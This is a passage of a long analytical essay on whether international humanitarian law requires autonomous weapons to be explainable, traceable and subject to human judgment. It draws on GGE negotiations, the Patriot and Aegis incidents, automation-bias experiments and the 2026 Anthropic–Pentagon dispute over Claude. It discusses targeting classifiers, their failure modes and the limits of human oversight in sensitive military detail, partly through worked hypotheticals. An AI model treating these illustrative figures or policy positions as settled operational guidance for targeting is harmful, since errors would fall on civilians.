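After an unlawful strike, the attacking state has to find the cause to prevent another, and may have to discipline or prosecute someone. Kwik and van Engers warn that opacity could protect designers and users from responsibility, because they could say that nobody could have foreseen the result. They compare this to the case of Coscia, an American trader convicted over an algorithm that placed false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for this function. If the algorithm had been told only to maximise profit and had learned to place false orders by itself, proving intent would have been much harder.

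Many munitions destroy themselves on impact, so investigators need records made beforehand. States in the GGE discussed this under the word "traceable". The British delegate tied the word to a system's data lineage and decision logic, and was willing to keep the concept if the text linked it to explainability. According to the United Nations transcript, she wanted outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on a system's development and use. Utrecht University proposed moving traceability to the paragraph on investigations and adding a request that states keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned.

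Utrecht's version is more useful to an investigator because it specifies something an army can store. The log should contain the model version, the last images, the scores, the threshold, the estimated position and every command received. A thermal image of 640 by 512 pixels is about 330 kilobytes at one byte per pixel. A munition could send one such image in 2.6 seconds over a link of one megabit per second, or six during an 18-second final approach. If the enemy jams the link, the record is lost with the munition.

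Investigators can rerun the decision if they have the image and the same version of the model. Suppose the munition struck a farm truck with a tank-like outline on churned earth. They can replace the earth in the image with a road, see the score drop from 0.995 to 0.27, and warn other units that have the same model. The finding then helps answer the questions about aim and expected harm before the next attack.

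The rest of the log covers the remaining questions. The position record shows whether the munition stayed within its limits, the scores and threshold show how it handled uncertainty, and the list of commands shows whether an abort order arrived in time. None of this requires anyone to interpret the network, which may be why governments find traceability easier to accept than explainability. Sullivan notes that the 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI doesn't mention explainability but calls for transparent and auditable data sources, design procedures and documentation.

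### Whether the law requires an explanation

Kwik and van Engers acknowledge that no rule of IHL prohibits opaque AI. But they argue that if nobody can interpret a weapon at all, a state using it would find several of its duties difficult or impossible to fulfil, so its use could be unlawful. In their view, a commander needs to know how the weapon is likely to behave in the planned attack, and can learn this from earlier reviews and from instructions on where not to use it. They therefore don't expect commanders to interpret models in the field.

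In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), the same two researchers conclude that IHL sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that performance should take priority once a weapon meets both minimums. The Asser Institute's *New publication* (2024) explains that the two can conflict because models that people can understand are typically simpler and predict less well.

Suppose an army has three candidate classifiers, which mistake 1%, 0.1% and 0.05% of civilian vehicles for tanks. The first is simple enough to read, the second has explanations that passed the forecasting test, and the third is completely opaque. In the place with 2,000 civilian vehicles, they would make 20, two and one wrong detections on average. Under the 2023 guideline, the army should choose the second classifier if the third falls below the legal minimum for explainability. This seems perverse because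 it adds an average of one wrong detection per attack. The best defence of the guideline is that all three rates come from tests, and the opaque model's rate is the least safe to apply elsewhere. But explainability has no unit of measurement, so a reviewer can't yet say where the minimum lies.

Wood doubts that explanations matter much once a weapon is in use. They help engineers design a system and trace its faults, but if no human supervises the weapon during an attack, nobody is there to read them. A list of explanations prepared in advance would be too long to use or would leave out cases that matter. He thinks soldiers need to predict what the weapon will do, and they can often do this without knowing why. For example, a handler knows from long experience when an assault dog is likely to misbehave, without being able to read its mind.

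The comparison works for a ground robot that trains with the same unit for years. It is less convincing for a munition that flies once, although a crew could learn from hundreds of identical ones. The handler's knowledge also comes from places where the two have worked together, so it has the same limits as a test report.

Sullivan takes the opposite view, arguing that commanders can't verify a target without knowing what information led a system to select it and how the system weighed that information. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) makes a similar point about systems that judge whether a person or object is a lawful target. The argument is strongest for people. A civilian loses protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, so a commander has to know what the person did, and can't learn that from a score of 0.97 for "fighter". The argument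 is weaker for a tank, because an error rate and a clear picture may be enough to verify it.

### Whether a well-tested black box is enough

One argument is that a reviewer who has good test results for a classifier shouldn't also need an explanation of how it works. Many people use conventional weapons without knowing how they work, and artillery officers rely on firing tables without calculating the physics themselves.

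William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether a process that nobody can explain can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets. A system may give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, and those reasons may later lead to disastrous errors. Buchan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) that without a sound technical explanation, a good test record "may be more luck than judgement".

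A good record in a long test, such as 3,000 civilian vehicles classified without an error, is unlikely to be luck. A well-tested black box is therefore good enough in the conditions of the test. Boothby's objection applies when those conditions change. For example, the tank detector's reliance on mud hardly affected its results until spring, when farm trucks drove onto ploughed fields.

Artillery is different because a shell's scatter depends on a few known quantities, such as range and wind, and changes gradually with them. An officer can estimate the scatter at 11 kilometres from measurements at 10 and 12, and engineers know which quantities to include in the table. The tank detector's testers, by contrast, had no reason to record the ground under each truck until an explanation or an accident drew attention to it. Engineers also usually understand the physics well enough to work out why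 a batch of shells fell short. Boothby notes that human errors are also easier to learn from than those of an AI system, whose cause may take a long time to find or never emerge.

Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set thresholds for different uses, perhaps on a scale from zero to ten. A single number would have the same weakness as UNIDIR's proposed grades, because a detector might score nine on a motorway and two in a ploughed field. Buchan's solution is more practical. If technical experts can't satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable, predictable and secure, the reviewer can restrict it to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control. An opaque classifier could then be acceptable against missiles at sea, where the army or navy can test it in nearly the conditions it will face. For use on a road with farm traffic,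 the reviewer should ask for a new test on that kind of road or an explanation that has already correctly predicted the weapon's decisions in unfamiliar places.

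## What operators must understand

A reviewer's restriction, such as a ban on use on roads with farm traffic, protects people only if the commander has read it and the operator can recognise such a road on a screen. They can lack this knowledge even when the weapon behaves very regularly, because a weapon can be predictable without being understandable, as UNIDIR uses those terms.

### Four combinations

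| Predictable? | Understood by the crew? | Case | What the commander can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A munition whose clock ends the flight after ten minutes | Work out the farthest point it can reach |
| Yes | No | The tank detector that relies on churned earth, in conditions like those of its test | Use the measured error rate |
| No | Yes | Five drones, each of which attacks the nearest vehicle that no other drone has taken, over a convoy of 12 | Assume that any of the 12 may be hit |
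| No | No | The same tank detector in a region where nobody has tested it | Limit the area, time and number of strikes, or not launch |

The five drones follow a rule that fits in one sentence. But if a gust delays one of them by a second, another may take its target first, and the group may strike a different set of five vehicles.

The crew of the tank detector can't tell when the detector's error rate stops being valid. The detector mistakes far more trucks for tanks on ploughed fields, but nothing in the crew's experience suggests that fields matter. A crew instructed not to use it over ploughed fields would know when to stop, even without knowing how the neural network came to rely on mud.

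Sometimes the developers understand a fault and the crew does not. In 1991 the Patriot air-defence system's software tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long. A battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours when it failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office later found that the Patriot office had warned users about "very long run times" a few days before the attack, without telling them how long was too long. The crew needed to know how many hours the system could safely run between restarts, but they didn't need to understand the rounding error behind the fault.

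### Why the knowledge has to be in people

The GGE's December 2025 text records that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. The proportionality rule concerns the harm that the people planning an attack expect, so even a perfect table of error rates stored in a munition's memory doesn't inform their decision if they have never seen it. Cancelling an attack likewise requires someone to realise that the facts have changed. A 2021 GGE report had already recommended that commanders and operators be able to properly assess a weapon's effects before using it.

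Before launch, the commander needs to know what the weapon can do and the conditions in which it fails. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* adds that users must understand the place where they will use the weapon as well as the weapon itself. For example, if a detector fails on ploughed fields, the commander needs to know whether farmers have ploughed the fields there that week.

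During the attack, the operator needs to know the weapon's current state and how much time is left to intervene. If the video is two seconds old and a command takes one second to arrive, the operator has only 12 of the 15 seconds calculated earlier for aborting a munition's final approach. The interface can calculate and show the remaining time.

An explanation of a single output might show that the detector's "tank" score came mostly from the ground around the vehicle. That could lead an operator to doubt the identification, but it doesn't show how often the detector is wrong in that setting, whether the munition is still inside its area, or how long the operator has to act.

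*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) says that to control an autonomous system, people must be able to observe its status, understand how it behaves and influence it. The paper also uses a standard three-level account of situation awareness. For example, an operator may see people on a road, understand that they are refugees inside the search area, and project that the munition will reach them in four minutes. A display that shows only a target score gives the operator little help in understanding the scene or projecting what will happen next.

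Puscas is also sceptical of displays that show, say, an 87% probability that a target is legitimate, because the operator still has to decide whether 87% is enough and what the other 13% means. But she cites studies in which seeing how uncertain a machine was helped people perform better, including when they took over from it. Both points can hold if operators have already been trained in what to do at each level of uncertainty.

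### Interfaces and training in the GGE's texts

In the December text, the GGE on LAWS listed "understandable human-machine interfaces" among the measures that states should provide. It also listed training, so that personnel understand the capabilities and limitations of a weapon's autonomous functions in the circumstances where they expect to use it. Another provision concerned automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance warrants. None of these measures requires the weapon to give reasons for individual outputs. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons similarly required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

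The phrase "readily understandable" can mislead designers. Several engineers Puscas interviewed thought a simple display may only hide a weapon's complexity from its user. For example, a screen with a green box around each target would be easy to read but conceal the ploughed fields.

Training therefore has to cover what the display leaves out. Puscas recommends teaching operators where a system is most vulnerable and how it changes between environments. One of her interviewees said that engineers tend to highlight where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. Operators also carry over habits from older equipment. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, trainers have no stable version to teach.

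Software updates cause a milder form of the same problem. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), describes how Tesla changed the driver-assistance software in two million cars after a safety recall. Drivers got no training, only a text summary that they could ignore. The study recommends qualification standards for users. An army could require crews to requalify whenever an update changes which objects its munition confuses.

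### Patriot and Aegis

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days of combat saw 41,000 aircraft sorties and only nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter. If the batteries had seen each flight once and mistaken one in 1,000 for a missile, they would have had about 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 82% of the alarms would have been false. A crew that knew this ratio would have had good reason to doubt any single alarm.

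The crews had too little time and training to question the computer's solution. Puscas notes that they had ten seconds to veto it, and that their displays were confusing and sometimes wrong. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita add that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and that critics found the training too focused on rote drills. In some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a human confirmed the wrong target. Breaking Defense reports that the F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put humans firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

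The CSET study compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system, because the two have nearly the same automatic modes. The Navy relied more on people, with several qualified sailors helping identify each radar track. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be malfunctioning. Yet the crew of an Aegis ship, the USS Vincennes, had shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people.

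Accounts conflict on why they did so. According to the CSET study, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, under extreme stress, reported it as military and descending. Puscas blames too much trust in Aegis and a poor display that made the airliner seem to be descending. Both could be right about the altitude, since a computer can hold the correct figure and display it badly. Their views on trust are incompatible, because the CSET account implies that the crew should have relied on Aegis more, and Puscas's implies that they should have relied on it less.

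Ding instead attributes the Vincennes and 2003 Patriot cases to a disconnect between the people who use military software and those who develop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly regards opacity and brittleness as design problems, not operator problems, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. Both accounts explain why crews lacked the knowledge they needed, but neither shows that crews could do without it. The comparison of Patriot with Aegis is also weak evidence about doctrine, since it rests on a handful of incidents in two very different wars. It does show that neither service's method of involving a person in the decision was enough to prevent a disaster.

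### Experiments on advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both automation bias and aversion to AI in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people with the most. This suggests that a short familiarisation course could make operators more prone to automation bias, though the experiment compared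 different people and didn't track anyone through a course.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to check three features of the aircraft, such as the shape of its tail. The results below on right and wrong advice come from the easier trials, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

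| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the AI was wrong, adjusted for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The third row is the most useful to a reviewer because it estimates how often a person fails to stop a machine's error. The last row probably overstates aversion, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to switch. Each cadet had five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets would have had about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them.

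The difference between the groups may not come from military training. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they answered in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that they haven't proved the cause.

Cadets also responded to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested in these conditions, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public barely distinguished between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' result is encouraging for displays that show operators whether a weapon is in conditions its testers have covered. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was unrelated to accuracy and cadets gained nothing by trusting it. Such a display could do harm if its information about testing is wrong.

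### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But those who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. Someone who understands a weapon well may therefore foresee its behaviour before launch and still be slow to cancel an attack.

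Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With a deliberately biased AI, their accuracy fell to 61.7%. Clinicians who also saw heat maps showing that the AI was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The maps should have exposed the fault, just as a heat map that highlights mud should reveal that a tank detector is relying on the mud instead of the tank. A munition's operator would have far less time than these clinicians to notice such a fault.

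A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, found that designs work best when they make people check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Accuracy can have the same effect. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a munition picks a wrong target once in 1,000 times and its operator catches half of these errors, so a wrong target gets through once in 2,000 times. Developers then cut the munition's error rate to one in 10,000, and the operator, who now rarely sees an error, catches only a tenth of them. A wrong target now gets through about once in 11,000 times, which is much better, but a reviewer who assumed that the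 operator would still catch half would have expected once in 20,000. Testers should therefore measure the weapon and its operator together.

### A separate legal requirement, or a means

The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on legal reviews, argues in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* that the law should require autonomous weapons to be explicable. This requirement would prohibit some kinds of system outright and give weapon reviewers and courts a basis for scrutinising the rest. The group points out that civilian law already imposes such duties on automated data processing. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* draws on Sullivan's work to argue that IHL already implies a similar requirement.

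On the other view, understanding matters only because it helps people make lawful decisions, and anything else that does so is equally good. Wood comes close to this view and thinks soldiers need to predict a weapon's behavior more than they need it explained. Türkiye resisted any new standards. According to the United Nations transcript, it said at the GGE that references to control and human judgment create no standards beyond existing IHL.

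The second view describes current law better, since no treaty requires explicability. It also fits the Dhahran case, where telling operators to restart the system every eight hours would have protected the soldiers just as well as explaining the binary arithmetic behind the failure. A blanket requirement for explicability could rule out even an opaque classifier with a long test record against missiles at sea.

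Simple rules work only if someone has discovered the failure condition, the crew can recognise it and there are few enough rules to remember. A crew can follow "not over ploughed fields" once testers have found the fault, but not "not where the images differ from the training data", because nobody can see that from a cockpit or a control room. Where a weapon has too many exceptions for a crew to learn, the supporters of a separate requirement have a point, but the remedy under existing law is to restrict the weapon to simpler places. A legal duty to show that commanders and operators know the weapon's limits would address the problem more directly than a duty to explain its outputs.

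### Tests of people as well as weapons

Such a duty would need evidence that few developers now collect. Researchers could test how well a crew understands the weapon's behavior by giving them the forecasting test suggested earlier for explanations, after only the normal training course. The test scenes should include known failures, such as trucks on ploughed fields. A crew that forecasts ordinary cases well but misses these has learned how the weapon behaves when it works but not when it fails, which matters more for estimating civilian harm.

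Interface trials could compare how well operators catch errors with different displays. One group might see a heat map for each target, while another might see the weapon's limits, such as "ploughed field: one truck in ten misidentified here" and "12 seconds left to abort". Testers would insert wrong targets and count how many of those attacks each group stopped in time.

Suppose operators follow 18% of wrong recommendations with one display and 8% with another. To detect that difference, the trial needs about 180 wrong recommendations per group, if the decisions are independent. Thirty-six operators per group could see five each. But errors have to be rare, or the operators will be more alert than they would be in service. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, each operator has to judge 500, which takes almost three hours at 20 seconds each. An army could run that trial in a week, without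 launching anything, and repeat it when the model or the display changes.

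## Whether technical research can replace human judgment

A crew that can forecast a weapon's behaviour perfectly still has to decide whether to launch it. Some engineers and lawyers think research could eventually make human decisions about particular targets unnecessary. They and their critics often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence.

The *performance claim* is that a machine could match the results of human attackers, for instance by striking no more civilian vehicles per tank than they do. Trials can test this. Suppose crews who guide missiles by camera mistake 0.4% of civilian vehicles for tanks, and the hypothetical munition mistakes 0.1%. Testers who showed each about 4,300 civilian vehicles would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

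The *reasoning claim* is that a machine could apply the legal tests, such as weighing expected harm against military advantage. The vehicle trial is no evidence for this, because neither the crews nor the munition had to weigh anything. Researchers could test the claim by giving a system and a group of experienced commanders the same written cases. They could then change one relevant fact at a time, such as the number of people in the house next door, and see whether the system's decision changes when the commanders' decision does.

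The *permission claim* is that the law lets a person rely on a machine for either task. Evidence for this claim has to come from treaties, court decisions and state practice, because experiments can't show what the law permits.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A mine-detection dog finds mines better than any soldier and does not apply the law, but an army engineer is still allowed to rely on it. A language model might analyse proportionality flawlessly in a written scenario, while a munition carrying the same model hits tractors because its camera is poor.

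### The comparison with human soldiers

Ronald Arkin, who built the ethical governor, has argued since 2009 that robots could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has more information. It also feels no fear or anger. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. He favoured a moratorium until robots could meet the human standard, and he didn't claim that existing ones did.

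The survey shows how badly people can behave but not how well a machine would perform. It also mostly concerns troops who meet civilians face to face, whereas a learned munition usually replaces a missile crew or a pilot, whose main error is misidentifying the target. The investigation of the coalition's strikes on ISIS would be a better baseline. Anger can also still affect an attack carried out by a machine, because an officer who wants revenge can lower the munition's threshold.

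The comparison also depends on how many attacks the army makes. Suppose a crew can check 50 civilian vehicles an hour and a group of munitions can check 2,000. At the error rates above, the crew would misidentify an average of one vehicle every five hours, and the munitions would misidentify two every hour. An army that used the munitions only for attacks its crews would have made anyway would cut its errors by three quarters, but if it used them to check forty times as many vehicles, it would make ten times as many errors.

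The performance claim is plausible for narrow tasks, and it may already be true of guns that defend ships against missiles. Better performance on those tasks wouldn't necessarily reduce total civilian harm.

### Judging weapons by their effects

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher made one of the best-known legal cases for autonomous weapons in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argued that a weapon's lawfulness depends on whether its user can direct it at military objectives and limit its effects, not on whether a human picks each target. In their view, an autonomous weapon could meet both conditions in a desert or on the high seas. For proportionality, they suggested that the weapon could estimate civilian harm as armies already do and compare it with a limit humans had set beforehand.

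This is largely right about which weapons the law bans. No article of Additional Protocol I requires a human to select each target. But the rules on attacks also govern how people decide. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. An officer who shells a village without checking who is there breaks this rule even if the shells hit only soldiers. Human Rights Watch similarly argues in a June 2026 briefing on military AI that using a system breaks the rules if attackers can't anticipate what it will do, whether or not civilians come to harm.

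A weapon's good record can't excuse a commander who had no reason to expect good results. Testing can provide that reason, and a commander who has read a sound test report for similar conditions has done part of what Article 57 requires.

### Judgment before launch

The most persuasive argument that autonomous weapons can be used lawfully is that a commander can exercise judgment in advance. For example, an officer might study recent reconnaissance of a valley, decide that destroying the tanks there justifies the risk to the few vehicles on its one road, and release munitions that spend ten minutes searching for targets. A human has then judged the attack as a whole, even though nobody looks at the individual targets.

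Several governments take this view. According to a United Nations transcript from the GGE's final session, Israel said that people might exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Canada said that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. Even the ICRC's delegate agreed that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, though the ICRC holds that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

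A judgment made in advance can go out of date. Suppose there is a 2% chance each minute of an event that would have changed the officer's decision, such as refugees entering the valley. After *t* minutes, the chance that no such event has happened is 0.98^*t*, which is 90% after five minutes, 82% after ten and 30% after an hour. The same reasoning applies to a cruise missile in flight, but its user has identified a particular building. The officer has approved whatever the munitions find, which is the gap in verification that Sari identified.

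Ireland wanted the GGE's text to require that people remain able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant human control and contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no human could usefully intervene.

The example of a ship under missile attack is a good one, but it doesn't extend to every fast weapon. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker who chooses a method that leaves no time for checks can't use the lack of time as an excuse. Unlike the ship's crew, an army hunting parked tanks chooses how quickly to attack, and can usually wait to check the targets again.

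An officer's judgment in advance is enough if the officer's reasons hold for every object the munitions might strike before they stop searching. Those reasons might hold across a patch of desert the size of a minefield, but on a road with farm traffic they would have to cover vehicles that nobody has seen yet.

### Duties that only people have

Critics reply that the law addresses people, not machines, as the GGE's December text records. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* lists a related point from earlier talks, that people must apply IHL through a responsible chain of command.

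The campaign group Article 36 (2019) holds that commanders, not machines, must apply the proportionality rule. It therefore considers it a mistake to argue, as opponents of autonomous weapons often do, that a machine couldn't apply the rule. Engineers who promise a machine that complies make the same mistake, because the commander would have the same duty even if the machine reasoned perfectly about proportionality.

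Supporters of autonomy can fairly answer that a duty on a person doesn't settle which tools the person may use, since commanders already rely on radar, computers and other people's reports. But relying on a machine differs from relying on a subordinate. A sergeant who identifies a target also has duties under IHL, can refuse an unlawful order and can stand trial. When a munition identifies the target, nobody with legal duties has done so, so the people who launched it have to justify relying on it.

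Panama told the GGE that human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible when the use of an autonomous weapon violates the law. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so if a munition destroys a bus because of a fault nobody knew about, there may be no one to convict.

An honest mistake by a pilot also leaves no one to prosecute, so the lack of a defendant doesn't by itself show that the weapon was unlawful. The state remains responsible for what its forces do, and can owe compensation even if no one committed a crime. Neglect spread over many people is a harder problem. The developer may have left tractors out of the tests, the reviewer may have accepted the gap, and the commander may never have heard of it, with no one's failure serious enough to punish. Good records of who knew what would help with this more than a better classifier would.

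### Weighing harm, and judging one attack

Proportionality seems especially hard to delegate to a machine, because no instrument can measure whether harm is excessive. Two honest commanders may agree on the expected deaths and the value of the target and still disagree about whether the attack is proportionate.

But people disagree too, and courts ask what a reasonable person in the attacker's position could have decided. Suppose a model predicted the majority view of a panel of experienced commanders in 95% of new cases, while individual commanders agreed with that majority in only 80%. The model's prediction would be useful evidence of what reasonable commanders think, and it would be hard to argue that an officer should ignore it.

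The model still wouldn't make the decision for the officer. The value of destroying a bridge depends on a battle plan that may have changed an hour ago, and the model's output would reflect that change only if someone had entered it. An army that left all such decisions to the model would also stop producing the human judgments needed to check it, particularly for kinds of attack that the original panel never considered.

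Critics also distinguish a statistical forecast from a judgment about a particular attack. In a 1977 example from legal philosophy, L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. Any one of them is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, but it would seem wrong to hold a spectator liable on that figure alone, because it reflects nothing the spectator did. Similarly, if 97.4% of a munition's detections in a valley are tanks, that figure describes the detections as a group, not the particular vehicle in front of the camera.

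The analogy is weaker than it looks, because the munition examines the particular vehicle. Its camera image is evidence about that vehicle, as a witness's description would be evidence about one spectator. A human gunner also relies on experience of other tanks to recognize a tank. But the critics are right that a score leaves out any information the model didn't receive. Human Rights Watch describes an operator in this position as applying the law to a representation of the situation that the operator cannot test.

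### The wording the GGE agreed

The GGE's final report requires "control and human judgment". According to the Chair's summary in a United Nations transcript, they are meant to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. Italy's delegate added that people can exercise them directly or indirectly.

The order of the words in the July draft's phrase "human judgement and control" was disputed. Israel objected that the phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom argued that human control is only one of the controls an army needs, and that keeping human judgment in applying the law is essential. On that reading, an engineer's software limit on the search area is a form of control, while the commander exercises judgment in deciding to rely on it. Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted the text to apply the word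 "human" to both judgment and control.

Paragraph 25 of the report, which EJIL: Talk! quotes, describes these weapons as systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging targets "without intervention by a human being operating the system". If such a weapon is subject to human judgment, people must exercise at least some of that judgment before it engages a target.

How much judgment is enough remains unclear. Panama regretted that the report had lost some of the guidance on applying judgment and control in practice. France listed limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters among the missing elements. That omission matters for weapons that use machine learning, because an officer can't judge an attack in advance if the weapon may later change those parameters.

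### Where governments stood in 2026

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objectives that are military by nature. Both proposals go beyond existing law. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. In an August working paper, the ICRC said it could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons against people would not pose a significant risk of violations. It also feared that police forces, criminals and armed groups would acquire them. Judging by the Chair's summary, the final report includes neither proposal. In a December blog post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the ICRC called for states to revisit the ban on anti-personnel systems.

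Austria said in September that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons. The agreed text fell well below its expectations, but Austria wanted to use it as the basis for a treaty that separates acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose the form. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, but it gave no figures in its statement to support this claim about performance. Besides denying that "control and human judgment" sets a new legal standard, Türkiye said in another United Nations transcript that the phrase doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

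The United States praised the paragraphs on control and human judgment and said the group had explained why both were necessary for complying with IHL. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats got "predictable" and "reliable" deleted from the text in the last 15 hours of talks. The two governments have also voted together at the UN. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024, because it feared the resolution was a step towards global governance of the technology.

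US policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target, but senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding.

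Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The practical effect depends on whether officials treat the memo as overriding the directive. Either way, the requirement is department policy, which the department can change without a treaty or an act of Congress. Commanders would still have their duties under IHL.

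### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability also came up in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Claude's developer. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement.

In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence, but that the leading AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make those systems more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but had to be free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide when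 the technology is ready than about whether it was ready.

Anthropic's restriction allowed other military uses. Human Rights Watch says US forces reportedly used Claude, inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. A person who approves a list of targets under time pressure may exercise little more judgment than one who launches an autonomous munition, especially given the automation bias described earlier.

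The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged this in court. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the results. In August, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

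Neither ruling depended on whether an AI system can select targets reliably, so neither is evidence for or against the performance claim. The dispute does show that an objection based on reliability can be temporary. Amodei's reason for refusing would no longer apply if the models improved enough, but most of the ICRC's reasons for calling for a ban on weapons that target people still would.

### What better models would change

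Models have improved quickly, so an argument that depends on their current faults may soon be out of date. Better models would weaken some of the objections more than others.

| Objection to relying on the machine | What a much better model would change |
|---|---|
| It misidentifies objects | A great deal, where the sensor records the difference |
| It can't follow complicated or changing orders | A great deal, if it can read orders and intelligence reports |
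| An object's status can depend on facts that no sensor records | Something, but only if the information reaches the weapon |
| Nobody can check how it weighs harm against advantage | Little, because there are no agreed right answers to test it against |
| Only people have duties under IHL | Nothing, unless states change the law |
| A machine should not decide to kill a person | Nothing, because the objection would apply to a perfectly accurate machine |

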